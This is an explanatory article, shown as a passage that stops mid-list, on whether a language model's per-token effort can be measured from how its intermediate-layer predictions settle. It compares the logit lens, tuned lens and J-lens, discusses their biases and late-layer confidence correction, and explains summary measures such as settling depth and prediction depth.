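# Measuring a Language Model's Effort on a Token from Its Layer-by-Layer Confidence

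## What effort can mean when every token passes through the same layers

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which are stacks of a few dozen layers. Each layer has the same structure but its own learned numbers. In a standard transformer, every token goes through every layer. Jerry Kaplan (2026) points out in *One Size Does Not Fit All* that producing the word "the" in the middle of a stock phrase therefore takes the same amount of arithmetic as producing the last digit of a sum.

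Although every token passes through the same layers, the model's predictions for some tokens settle after a few layers, while others keep changing until near the end. Researchers can see this by reading out predictions from intermediate layers. Several groups have proposed effort measures, which turn this difference into a number for how hard the model worked, under names such as "thinking effort", "cognitive effort" or "computational effort". Whether these numbers measure effort depends on what effort could mean in a model that does almost the same arithmetic every time.

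### From a token to a prediction

For each token the model looks up a list of numbers, a vector. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector for one token that each layer reads and adds to. It has 1,536 entries in the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Jerry Kaplan studied. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms what the vector holds. Both parts add their results to the vector and overwrite nothing. If h₀ is the starting vector and Fᵢ is what layer i contributes, then

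hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + Fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁)

(the notation leaves out the earlier tokens, which Fᵢ also depends on). After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary and so gives every token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), with the sum running over all tokens w.

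The entropy of this distribution, −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), measures how spread out it is. It is 0 bits if one token has all the probability and 1 bit if two tokens share it equally. The surprisal of the token x that actually occurs is −log₂ p(x). Average surprisal over a text is the usual training loss, apart from the base of the logarithm.

All layers write to one vector of constant size, so the unembedding matrix can be applied after a middle layer as well as after the final one. The result is a prediction from that middle layer.

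### What one token costs

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Almost all of a model's parameters, its learned numbers, are entries in matrices, and matrix multiplication uses each entry for one multiplication and one addition per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives a rule of thumb of about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion FLOPs on each token, whatever the token is.

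A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the amount of computation per token is constant. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their matrices. They normally use the same number of matrices for each token, so the amount of computation is lower but about as constant. Only special designs let the depth vary, such as the one in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), which stops processing spaces earlier than words.

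Attention adds computation that does vary from token to token. With L layers, vectors of width d and a text of n tokens, it averages about 2·L·n·d FLOPs per token. *CWM* (2025), the report on an open-weights coding model, contains the derivation. Each layer performs two large multiplications, one to score the other tokens and one to blend their contents, and each takes 2·n·d FLOPs per token. A token attends only to what came before it, which halves the total.

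A model of about 7 billion parameters commonly has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. In a text of 1,000 tokens, attention adds 0.26 billion FLOPs per token to such a model's computation, under 2 percent of the total. In a text of 100,000 tokens, it adds 26 billion, nearly twice the FLOPs from the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues could drop the attention term because their contexts were short (mostly 1,024 tokens) and their models wide. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) keeps it because dropping it would bias the count for small models with long contexts.

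The computation used for each token is not strictly constant. It grows with the amount of text before the token, regardless of the token's difficulty. A comma at the end of a long contract therefore takes more computation than the decisive digit of a short calculation.

The remaining computation is the multiplication by the unembedding matrix. Jerry Kaplan estimates that in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this takes about as much compute as five ordinary layers. The model normally does it once per token. Getting a prediction from each of the 28 layers requires 28 multiplications, and the extra ones take roughly four times as much compute as the normal forward pass.

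### Four things the word may name

A 7-billion-parameter model might be given two prompts. The first is "I tossed a fair coin and it came up", and the next token is "heads" or "tails". The second is "4,738,261 + 5,261,739 =". The answer, 10,000,000, begins with a 1 only because a carry runs all the way from the rightmost column. If the last digit of the second number were one lower, the answer would be 9,999,999. The model might give the correct first digit a probability of 99 percent and one other token the remaining 1 percent.

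| What "effort" may name | Coin toss | Long sum |
|---|---|---|
| Computation spent: the FLOPs actually carried out | about 14 billion | about 14 billion |
| Computation needed: the least computation that would give the same prediction | very little | more, since a carry must pass through seven columns |
| Difficulty of the input: how prone a person or a model is to get it wrong | any guess fails half the time | awkward in the head, easy on paper |
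| Uncertainty of the output: the entropy of the final distribution | 1 bit | about 0.08 bits |

The amount of computation a model uses on a token is easy to count, but it hardly differs between the prompts. When most people say that a model worked hard, they probably mean how much computation the prediction needed. Nobody can measure that directly, because they would have to show that the model couldn't have made the same prediction with less computation.

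The notion is older than language models. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett recommends a measure he calls logical depth, which is roughly the number of steps in the plausible computational history of an object. Suppose a universal computer runs random programs. P(x) is the probability that it prints the string x and halts, and Pₜ(x) is the probability that it does so within t steps. The string is "t deep with b bits confidence" if Pₜ(x)/P(x) is below 2⁻ᵇ, which means that nearly all the ways of producing x take longer than t. By this measure, the most predictable and least predictable strings are both shallow. A row of zeros is shallow because a short, fast program prints it. A record of coin tosses is shallow because it has no pattern to exploit, so a program that contains the string and copies it out is about as good as any, and that program is fast. The second million digits of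 pi look just as random, but a small, slow program produces them, and they may be deep, though Bennett notes that this remained unproven.

Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, found the same pattern in trained networks. They trained a 12-layer transformer on a mixture of four kinds of sequence: repeated memorised snippets, output from a small fixed set of probabilistic automata, output from new automata that the model had to infer from examples in its context, and random tokens. A probabilistic automaton is a simple machine that moves at random between states and emits a token at each move. Average surprisal was low for the memorised material, intermediate for the new automata and highest for the random tokens. Their measure, which captures how much information the network's middle vectors carry beyond what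 earlier vectors predict, was high only for the new automata. The researchers themselves decided which task required real computation, but they had built the tasks for that purpose and the ranking is hard to dispute.

In that experiment, surprisal is high even though there is little to compute. The long sum illustrates the opposite, since its answer has low surprisal but took work to reach. *Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that any given reduction in loss can be arbitrarily hard to achieve.

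Uncertainty also depends on the model. A weaker model that cannot carry through seven columns gives 1 and 9 nearly equal probability when predicting the sum, so its entropy approaches 1 bit even though the sum has only one correct answer. High entropy can mean that the outcome is random or that the model failed to do a computation, and we can't tell which from the entropy alone.

Difficulty can also mean different things. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) distinguishes several views of it for image classifiers. On a statistical view, an example is hard if models tend to misclassify it when they haven't trained on it. On a learning view, it is hard if a model gets it right for good only late in training. The paper adds a computational view, on which an example is hard if the network's answer becomes fixed only in its later layers.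 On average, images whose answers became fixed in later layers were also learned later and classified less accurately. This correlation makes it easy to mistake one kind of difficulty for another.

The same answer token can need a lot of computation in one text and almost none in another, depending on what the model has already written. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a transformer can take for a single token, and *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) draws the usual conclusion that tasks needing more steps require written-out intermediate steps. A model that writes out an addition column by column spreads the work over many tokens, each of which passes through the same layers. By the time it states the result, it may only have to copy digits from the lines above.

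### From late settling to more work

Effort measures infer that a model did more work to reach a prediction if the prediction settled late in the stack. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) state this outright in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, where they count a prediction that stabilises in early layers as less thinking and one that later layers keep revising as more. They illustrate this with OpenAI's open-weights model GPT-OSS-120B answering a science question. Words such as "and" and "is" often settled in fairly shallow layers, whereas the tokens after a plus or an equals sign, and the answer itself, settled in deep ones. The answer "13" settled progressively earlier once it had appeared, as one would expect if repeating a result takes less work than deriving it.

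In *HyperLens*, Lu, Fan and Xu (2026) express the same intuition in terms of confidence. The probability of the leading tokens should climb quickly from layer to layer on an easy task and stay low for longer on a hard one. They report that existing readouts often fail to show this difference, so they built another.

Set against the four meanings, this is an inference from something observable, the layer at which the prediction stops changing, to computation needed. Computation spent does not come into it, since the remaining layers run regardless. One direction of the argument is fairly solid. If the readout at layer 10 of 32 already gives the final answer, then ten layers plus the readout were enough for that prediction, provided the readout itself does little work. (The other 22 layers may still have mattered for the text as a whole, because later tokens attend to what this token left behind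 in every layer.)

The reverse inference is much weaker. If a prediction settles at layer 30, that shows only that this readout did not detect the answer sooner. The answer may have been present earlier in a form the readout misses, or two candidates may have been so close that a tiny change in a late layer swapped them. If "heads" and "tails" each have almost 50 percent probability, the leading token could flip in the last layer with very little effort.

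Late settling is also common. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) records, for six models, the layer from which the top prediction no longer changes. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33 percent in Llama-3.1-8B to 85 percent in GPT-OSS-20B, and it exceeded half in five of the six models. It is unlikely that 85 percent of the tokens a model writes require much effort, so some of the late settling presumably comes from the model's design or the readout and has little to do with the individual token.

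The idea comes from two older lines of work. Engineers working on early stopping let a model skip its remaining layers once a prediction looks safe, and their success suggested that easy inputs need less computation. Baldock and colleagues built on this in their work on example difficulty, using the layer at which a prediction becomes fixed as a measure of difficulty. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) calls it a widespread assumption that models solve easy tasks in fewer layer-wise steps.

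Four explicit effort measures for language models appeared in little more than a year. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber introduced a hidden-state measure in March 2025. In December, Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues proposed comparing the full model's distribution with that of a shallow auxiliary head, which can be a single transformer block. They reason that if the head gives nearly the same prediction as the full model, the model is not computing anything very complex. Chen and colleagues' late-settling count followed in February 2026, and Lu and colleagues' confidence-based measure in May.

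These measures differ in whether higher values go with more accurate answers. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber found that a model's solutions to mathematics problems were more often correct when their measure was high, and Chen and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with the share of late-settling tokens. But Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues found that reasoning was more accurate where their measure was low. Differences in models and problems may explain part of this conflict, but the results still give reason to doubt that all the measures track the same quantity.

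## Reading a prediction out of a middle layer, and what distorts it

The late-settling count and the confidence-based measure both need a probability distribution over the next token at every layer. A transformer produces one only after its last layer, so researchers construct the others with a layer readout. Their choice of readout changes how early a prediction seems to settle and how confident it looks before then.

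### The logit lens

The simplest readout is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. (Logits are the scores that softmax turns into probabilities.) It takes the vector hℓ that a token has after layer ℓ and applies the model's own final steps to it:

1. Normalise the vector. In the common version, LayerNorm, this means subtracting the mean of the entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift to each entry.
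2. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W to get the scores.
3. Apply softmax to the scores.

In one line,

pℓ = softmax(W · Norm(hℓ)).

At the last layer, the prediction is the model's output. At an earlier layer, it is hypothetical. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it for non-experts as what the model would choose if it had to commit at that layer.

The hypothetical rests on a strong assumption. In a model with L layers, the final vector is the middle vector plus everything the later layers add:

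h_L = hℓ + Fℓ₊₁(hℓ) + … + F_L(h_{L−1}).

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logit lens sets all the F terms to zero, treating the remaining layers as if they added nothing. Since they do add something, the lens is useful only if the middle vector already expresses its content in the form that the output stage uses. In GPT-2, the model on which nostalgebraist tried the method, the middle vectors are close enough to that form, and the readouts approach the final answer fairly steadily.

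The assumption can fail in two ways. First, the later layers may add roughly the same vector whatever the token is. The output stage was trained with that vector present. A middle layer lacks it, so the lens consistently gives the same words too much or too little probability. Second, a middle layer may already encode "Paris", but along a different direction from the one the unembedding matrix associates with "Paris". The lens then doesn't show "Paris" until a later layer converts one direction into the other.

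Belrose and colleagues found signs of both problems. To measure the first, they averaged the lens's predictions over many texts and compared the result with the model's average final predictions. Their yardstick was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log₂(p(v)/q(v)),

where p is the model's distribution and q the lens's. It is zero if the two are the same. A readout can be unsure about every single token and still pass this test, as long as it gives each word the right probability on average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means that it gave the words the model tends to predict probabilities 16 to 32 times too low (as a geometric average). For comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

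A bias of that size matters for effort measures. If the lens always gives too little probability to certain words in the middle layers, their probability will always climb later, whatever the text. That climb could look like work on the problem even though it comes only from the bias. Belrose and colleagues argue that a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that one can predict in advance, so a biased trajectory doesn't show a model updating on evidence.

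The lens hardly works in some models. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. Nostalgebraist tried to fix this for the GPT-Neo models by running the middle vector through the last layer before the output stage, which partly worked. HyperLens, the readout used in Lu and colleagues' measure, extends this idea by running the vector through several of the last layers. The number of layers used is called the focal depth.

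### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' own remedy, the tuned lens, corrects the vector before reading it:

pℓ = softmax(W · Norm(Aℓhℓ + bℓ)).

Each layer has its own affine transformation, consisting of a square matrix Aℓ and a vector bℓ. The matrix converts the layer's directions into those of the final layer, and the vector makes up for what the later layers add on average. For a model with vectors of 1,536 entries, Aℓ holds about 2.4 million numbers.

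The researchers leave the model unchanged and adjust only Aℓ and bℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. This trains the lens to match the model's final prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. Training starts from the plain logit lens (Aℓ as the identity matrix, bℓ as zero) and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million in all. Training a full set of lenses takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

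The correction removed most of the bias and made the readouts much better predictors of the next token in all the model families Belrose and colleagues tried. It can also reverse a finding about depth. They computed prediction depth, the layer from which the top prediction no longer changes, for questions given to Pythia 12B, and correlated it with how late in training the model's answer to each question became fixed. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The model and the questions were the same, so whether questions learned late seemed to need more layers or fewer depended only on the readout. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

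More recent comparisons disagree about how much the choice of lens matters. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36 and made one computation visible six layers earlier. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 yes-or-no questions and found no sign of a significant difference, though it describes this check as exploratory. Its readout was simpler because it only compared two answer tokens, and many distortions may cancel in such a comparison.

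### Does the correction reveal a prediction or supply it?

When a tuned lens shows the answer at layer 10 and the logit lens shows it only at layer 16, the answer may already have been present at layer 10, or the tuned lens may have learned to do part of what layers 11 to 16 do. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adopts the first explanation when it describes the tuned lens as revealing that factual information often emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests.

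Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) chose the untrained lens in *Calibration Across Layers* because, they argue, reading the vector with the model's own output matrix avoids introducing supervision and better reflects the model's internal confidence. They object mainly to separate classifiers trained on middle layers, which have more freedom than a tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues had tried to limit that freedom by training their lens on the model's own output, so that it couldn't improve its fit by learning facts the model hasn't learned.

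Even with that target, the tuned lens can still learn some of what the later layers do. An ideal tuned lens imitates the remaining layers as closely as a single affine map can, and some of what those layers do may be simple enough to imitate. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) describe a possible example in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 small, whose 12 layers they number from 0 to 11, prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". With the logit lens, the country's name stood out at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10. They traced the switch to the constant term in a linear approximation of layer 10's feed-forward network. A tuned lens fitted at layer 9 might learn to add a similar term, and would then show "Paris" where the model had only computed "France".

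Belrose and colleagues' causal experiments provide evidence on the dispute but don't settle it. They searched for the directions in the middle vector that most affected the tuned lens, erased each one, and ran the remaining layers. In Pythia 410M at layer 18, directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This rules out a lens that relies on features irrelevant to the model. But a lens that imitates the later layers would also pass this test, because it would rely on the same features as those layers.

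In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) compare the lens with the model's behaviour more directly. They took the vector from one layer of a model labelling a text as positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D, but at a late layer it answered "positive" or "negative". In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, the switch happened near the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. In Llama3-8B it didn't, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, kept appearing among the top-ranked tokens.

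Part of the dispute over whether the answer was already in the layer or the lens's matrix completed it may not matter for effort measures. The extra matrix multiplication takes only about a twelfth of the arithmetic of a standard layer, so an early answer shows that few layers were enough in either case. The dispute matters more for claims about which layers produce an answer, because a tuned lens may show the answer as settled several layers before the model's own layers produce it.

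A trained lens's scores also contain information beyond the model's answer. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models with images and questions such as whether there was a blue sphere in the picture. The tuned-lens scores of just the two leading tokens, "yes" and "no", traced across the layers, were enough to recover much of what the full vectors held about the scene, including details that were not in the question, such as the sphere's size and material. So two trajectories with the same answer can differ in shape because the pictures differ, even if the questions are equally hard. The probes that recovered these details show only that the information is available, and the model may not have used it.

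A newer readout, the J-lens, gets its correction from the model's later layers directly. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which uses it to study AI agents that give in to a majority, writes it as

pℓ = softmax(W · Norm(Jℓhℓ)), with Jℓ = E[∂h_L/∂hℓ].

The Jacobian ∂h_L/∂hℓ is a matrix of how much each entry of the final vector changes in response to a small change in each entry of the middle vector. The J-lens uses Jℓ, the average of this matrix over ordinary text. If the later layers added nothing, Jℓ would be the identity matrix and the J-lens would reduce to the logit lens.

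| Readout | Correction to the middle vector | What it assumes about the remaining layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none | they add nothing |
| Tuned lens | a matrix and a vector, fitted to the model's final predictions | one affine map per layer can stand in for them |
| J-lens | a matrix of average sensitivities | they respond to every input roughly as they do on average |

The J-lens isn't fitted to predictions, so one objection to the tuned lens doesn't apply to it. But it still includes the average effect of the later layers, so it doesn't isolate what the middle layer has computed by itself.

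These readouts can disagree about the same vectors. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) applied them to models that handle both text and pictures, and counted a success if the name of the relevant object was among the ten most likely tokens. At the best token position in one model, SenseNova-U1, the logit lens and the J-lens succeeded on most questions, but the paper does not report the same success for the tuned lens. One possible reason is that the tuned lens was fitted on only 200 passages of plain text, whereas Belrose and colleagues used millions of tokens. An effort measure based on a poorly trained tuned lens will also be less reliable.

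### Frequent words in the early layers

Even a well-trained lens favors very common tokens in the earliest layers. Gupta and colleagues cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and recorded the tuned lens's top prediction at every layer of four models. The ten most frequent tokens, which include "the" and common punctuation, make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia-6.9B, they accounted for more than 75 percent of the top predictions at the first layer and about 33 percent at the last.

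The model's final choice differed from the first-layer prediction about 80 percent of the time when that prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens, and almost always when it was a rare token, one outside the thousand most frequent.

Gupta and colleagues describe the early predictions as statistical guesses. In the first layers, the model has gathered little context and hasn't reached the facts stored in the middle of the network, so its best guess is a common word. With the logit lens, however, they found that rare tokens dominated the early layers. They attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode those layers. Most tokens in the vocabulary are rare, so a readout that fails more or less at random will mostly show rare tokens.

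They also considered whether the tuned lens creates the pattern it shows. Its training objective gives frequent tokens more weight, so it might only learn to decode those. They offer three pieces of evidence against this:

- The lens's average probability for each token matches that of the final layer, so it doesn't give frequent tokens too much probability overall.
- The training objective is the same at every layer, but frequent tokens dominate only in the early ones.
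- When they retrained the lens with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers.

The retraining is the strongest evidence of the three, although it changed the weight of only one word. A correction that learns to favour "a" and other common words may raise "the" along with them. The first two observations are equally consistent with early vectors containing no information about the next token. In that case, the lens would minimise its training loss by always returning the average distribution, in which a common word ranks first. Its output would match the final layer's on average, and the pattern would fade in deeper layers as the vectors became more informative.

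Either way, the early layers contain little about the specific next token. It is doubtful whether the model makes a guess there, because a standard transformer passes the layer 1 vector on to later layers without first turning it into the word "the".

This makes frequent words start a confidence trajectory at a higher probability. "The" makes up 4 to 5 percent of the text, so a tuned lens with no information would give it a probability of about 5 percent, compared with almost zero for a rare noun. If the text does continue with "the", the default prediction was already correct, and the token can appear to have settled at layer 1 even though the model has not yet computed anything that helps predict it. The logit lens doesn't give common words this advantage, but its early predictions carry little information about any word.

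### Confidence that falls after the answer is fixed

A different problem arises in the late layers, where confidence can change while the answer stays the same. This can happen because softmax probabilities depend on how far apart the scores are. If three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 87, 12 and 2 percent (after rounding). Halving the scores keeps the tokens in the same order but changes the probabilities to 67, 24 and 9 percent, so the leading token loses 20 percentage points.

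Joshi and colleagues looked for such changes in four open-weights models: Phi-2, Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They mainly used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. At each layer they applied the logit lens, took the top token and its probability as the model's answer and confidence, and checked how well confidence matched accuracy. To do this they sorted the answers into bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error (ECE):

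ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A bin of answers with an average confidence of 90 percent, of which 70 percent are right, has a gap of 20 points.

In Phi-2, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 25 percent until layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. The calibration error kept rising until about layer 28, as the readout became overconfident, and then fell towards the last layer. Accuracy barely changed while the error fell, so the improvement came from a change in confidence. Joshi and colleagues call this the confidence correction phase, and they saw similar trends in the other three models.

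They then tried to produce the correction themselves by averaging the directions in which Phi-2's last three layers move the vector and adding a little of that average to the vector while the model ran. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy, even on question sets they had not used to find the direction. The direction found in Phi-2 did not carry over to Mistral or Llama-2.

Earlier work had identified a possible mechanism, "entropy neurons" in the final layer that write into directions with little direct effect on the output scores. These neurons can still affect the scores indirectly, because normalisation fixes the overall size of the vector. If a layer adds a large component in one of these directions, normalisation shrinks the rest of the vector, and the scores move closer together. Joshi and colleagues tested the role of these directions by removing the weakest 5, 10 and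 15 percent of the output matrix's components. Calibration shifted a little in both directions, so this mechanism is probably only part of the explanation.

Two limits matter for effort measures. First, the correction phase was clearest on knowledge questions. On reasoning tasks, accuracy kept rising through the late layers, and Joshi and colleagues could not easily separate recalibration from continued progress on the answer. Second, *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applied Joshi and colleagues' confidence measure to language models that detect fake news by answering A or B. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word rather than A or B, so high confidence there doesn't show how confident the model is in its answer.

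Lv and colleagues had found a sharper drop the year before. They made 225 prompts by combining 15 capitals with 15 sentence templates, and followed the probability of the right capital through GPT-2 small. It rose in the later layers and then fell steeply before the output. They attributed the fall to two effects in the last layer. Most of its attention heads attended to the first token of the prompt and brought in common words such as "and" and "a". The feed-forward network then pushed the vector towards an average token, weighted by word frequency.

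When Lv and colleagues blocked the first effect and subtracted the second, the final probability of the correct capital rose from 5.53 to 25.93 percent. This is better evidence than a readout alone, because they changed what the last layer did and the model's actual output changed. A drop between two layers on a logit-lens curve might come from the lens's errors at middle layers.

They call it a mechanism against overconfidence, since training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. They found the drop in models up to Llama-2 7B, but they tested the explanation for the feed-forward network only in the GPT-2 family. Some of the drop may also be reasonable given the text. "The capital of France is" can continue with "not" or "located" as well as with "Paris", and GPT-2 small often gave such continuations a higher probability. The drop was much smaller when the prompt included one or two completed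 examples, which make it clear that a city's name should follow.

Lowering an overconfident probability is useful computation that reduces the model's training loss, but it doesn't help the model decide between Paris and Lyon. Effort measures differ in whether they count this recalibration. Prediction depth follows only the top token, so it ignores the late drop. Lv and colleagues say earlier studies of factual recall also missed the drop because they tracked the answer's rank. Settling depth compares whole distributions, so a large enough recalibration can make a token look unsettled until the last few layers. A measure that sums missing confidence over the layers would also count the drop as extra effort.

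### Why layer numbers do not carry over between models

Readable predictions tend to appear late in the stack, though how late depends on the model. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in terms of stages. They studied 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some of these models, they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their accuracy in predicting the top token, and changes at the ends of the stack did the most damage. This suggests that the middle layers do somewhat interchangeable work, while the first and last have more specialised roles.

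Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, with attention focused on nearby text.
2. **Feature engineering.** The next layers build up information about meaning but make little progress towards the next token.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the middle of the stack, many components together turn that information into candidate tokens.
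4. **Residual sharpening.** The final layers remove what is no longer needed and adjust the final distribution.

The second stage explains why a layer can hold a lot of information about the text and still give an uninformative readout. Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. The classifiers worked best on vectors from the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave a high-entropy distribution. During a flat stretch at the start of a confidence trajectory, the model may be processing the meaning of the text, which a next-token readout doesn't show. The flat stretch therefore doesn't mean that the model is doing nothing or having difficulty.

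The third and fourth stages vary between model families. Lad and colleagues counted "prediction neurons", units in the feed-forward networks that raise the probability of particular tokens, and "suppression neurons", which lower it. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint of the network and were most common about 85 percent of the way through, after which suppression neurons predominated. These neurons were five to eight times as dense in the best-performing Phi models as in GPT-2, and three to seven times as dense as in Pythia. In GPT-2 and the newer Phi models, the readout approached the final distribution more steeply and smoothly than in Pythia. In some Pythia models, entropy rose again in the last layers, which is another case of late confidence loss.

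Lad and colleagues could not identify what causes the differences between GPT-2 and Pythia. The two families differ in several ways. For example, Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward network in parallel within a layer, while GPT-2 runs them one after the other. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens, which may affect the predictions that the logit lens reads from its middle layers.

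Raw layer numbers are useless for comparing models, since layer 11 is the last layer of GPT-2 small but lies in the first quarter of GPT-2 XL. Dividing by the total number of layers only partly solves this. Lv and colleagues ran the capital-city task on three sizes of GPT-2 with the same readout. The capital first overtook the country after 92 percent of the layers in the small model, 67 percent in the medium one and 64 percent in the large one, though in the large model the lead was marginal until 78 percent. The models may differ only in where they turn their information into candidate tokens, so these percentages don't show that naming a capital took a larger share of the effort in GPT-2 small than in GPT-2 medium.

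The same caution applies to the six models mentioned earlier, whose rates of late settling vary widely. A model whose third stage begins late will have more late-settling tokens on every kind of text. Comparing inputs is safer within one model and with one readout, because the position of the stages and much of the lens's bias are then the same for both inputs. Even then, the inputs should call for similar kinds of words, or differences in word frequency can be mistaken for differences in effort.

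## Turning the layer-by-layer predictions into one number

A readout applied to a 32-layer model gives 32 probability distributions for every token. To reduce them to one measure of effort, researchers make two choices. They choose what to score at each layer, such as the probability of the most likely word, which gives a curve across the layers. They also choose how to summarise that curve, for example by the area above it or by the layer where it crosses a threshold. Either choice can change which of two tokens seems to have taken more effort.

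### What to score at each layer

Most measures use one of four scores:

- the probability of the leading word at that layer, whichever word it is (Lu and colleagues build their refinement area on a version of this)
- the entropy of the layer's distribution, which also ignores which word is leading
- the probability of one fixed word, usually the one the model finally predicts
- the distance between the layer's distribution and the final one, which Chen and colleagues use for their deep-thinking ratio (DTR)

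The leading word's probability and the entropy both include uncertainty that remains in the output. Suppose a model gives "heads" and "tails" 50 percent each at every layer. The distance to the final distribution is zero throughout, so by that measure the model seems to make no effort. The leading word's probability stays at one half, which looks like effort at every layer.

The fixed word can also be the correct answer, if the researchers know it. Hu and colleagues score its log probability, its rank among all tokens, and its log-odds against a tempting wrong answer. For the capital of Illinois, the log-odds are log p(Springfield) − log p(Chicago). These scores measure progress towards the correct answer, which isn't always the model's final answer. If a model favours Chicago at every layer, it has settled on an answer early, but its log-odds never turn positive.

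For the distance between distributions, Chen and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares both distributions with their average. If p_L is the final distribution, pℓ the one at layer ℓ, m = (p_L + pℓ)/2 their average and H the entropy, then

JSD = H(m) − ½H(p_L) − ½H(pℓ).

If the two distributions are identical, their average is the same as both of them and the JSD is 0. If they have no words in common, the entropy of their average is exactly 1 bit higher than the mean of their entropies, because it includes the uncertainty about which distribution a word will come from. The JSD therefore always lies between 0 and 1 bit. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change it. The KL divergence has neither property, and it is infinite if q gives zero probability to a word that has a nonzero probability under p.

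The maximum of 1 assumes base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, the maximum is about 0.69 because the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

### How to summarise the curve

Some summaries are layer numbers. Settling depth is the first layer whose predicted distribution is within a set threshold distance of the final one. Prediction depth is the layer from which the top word no longer changes, so it needs no threshold. Hu and colleagues use a similar measure, "time to decision", which is the layer from which the model consistently prefers the correct answer. If the model never does, they assign the last layer, so a wrong answer the model settled on at layer 1 gets the same value as a right answer it reached at the last layer.

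Another option is to use the layer where the prediction changes most from the previous layer. This number doesn't show how large that change was or whether the prediction kept changing afterwards.

An area adds up the scores over the layers, so it depends on both how unsettled the prediction was and for how many layers. Hu and colleagues sum entropy this way. For log-odds, they keep one sum for the layers that favour the right answer and another for the layers that favour the wrong one. In a single sum, an early lead for Chicago could cancel out a later lead for Springfield.

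Another measure is the number of reversals. Fedzechkina and colleagues studied three vision-language models that judged photographs, counting how often the tuned lens's prediction switched between "yes" and "no" from one layer to the next. The average count rose as they added noise to the photographs, and was higher for less conspicuous objects. They conclude that noise and low visibility delay the model's convergence. The count alone doesn't show this, because it leaves out when the switches happened. A prediction that switches five times, all in the first ten layers, gets a higher count than one that switches once in the last layer, even though it settles earlier.

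### Where prediction depth comes from

Baldock and colleagues introduced prediction depth in 2021 for image classifiers. They trained two convolutional networks (ResNet18 and VGG16) and a plain stack of fully connected layers on four sets of small images, which included clothing, house numbers and photographs of animals. To read a label out of a middle layer, they used nearest-neighbour probes:

1. Record the vector that each training image has at that layer.
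2. Find the 30 training images whose vectors are closest to that of the image in question.
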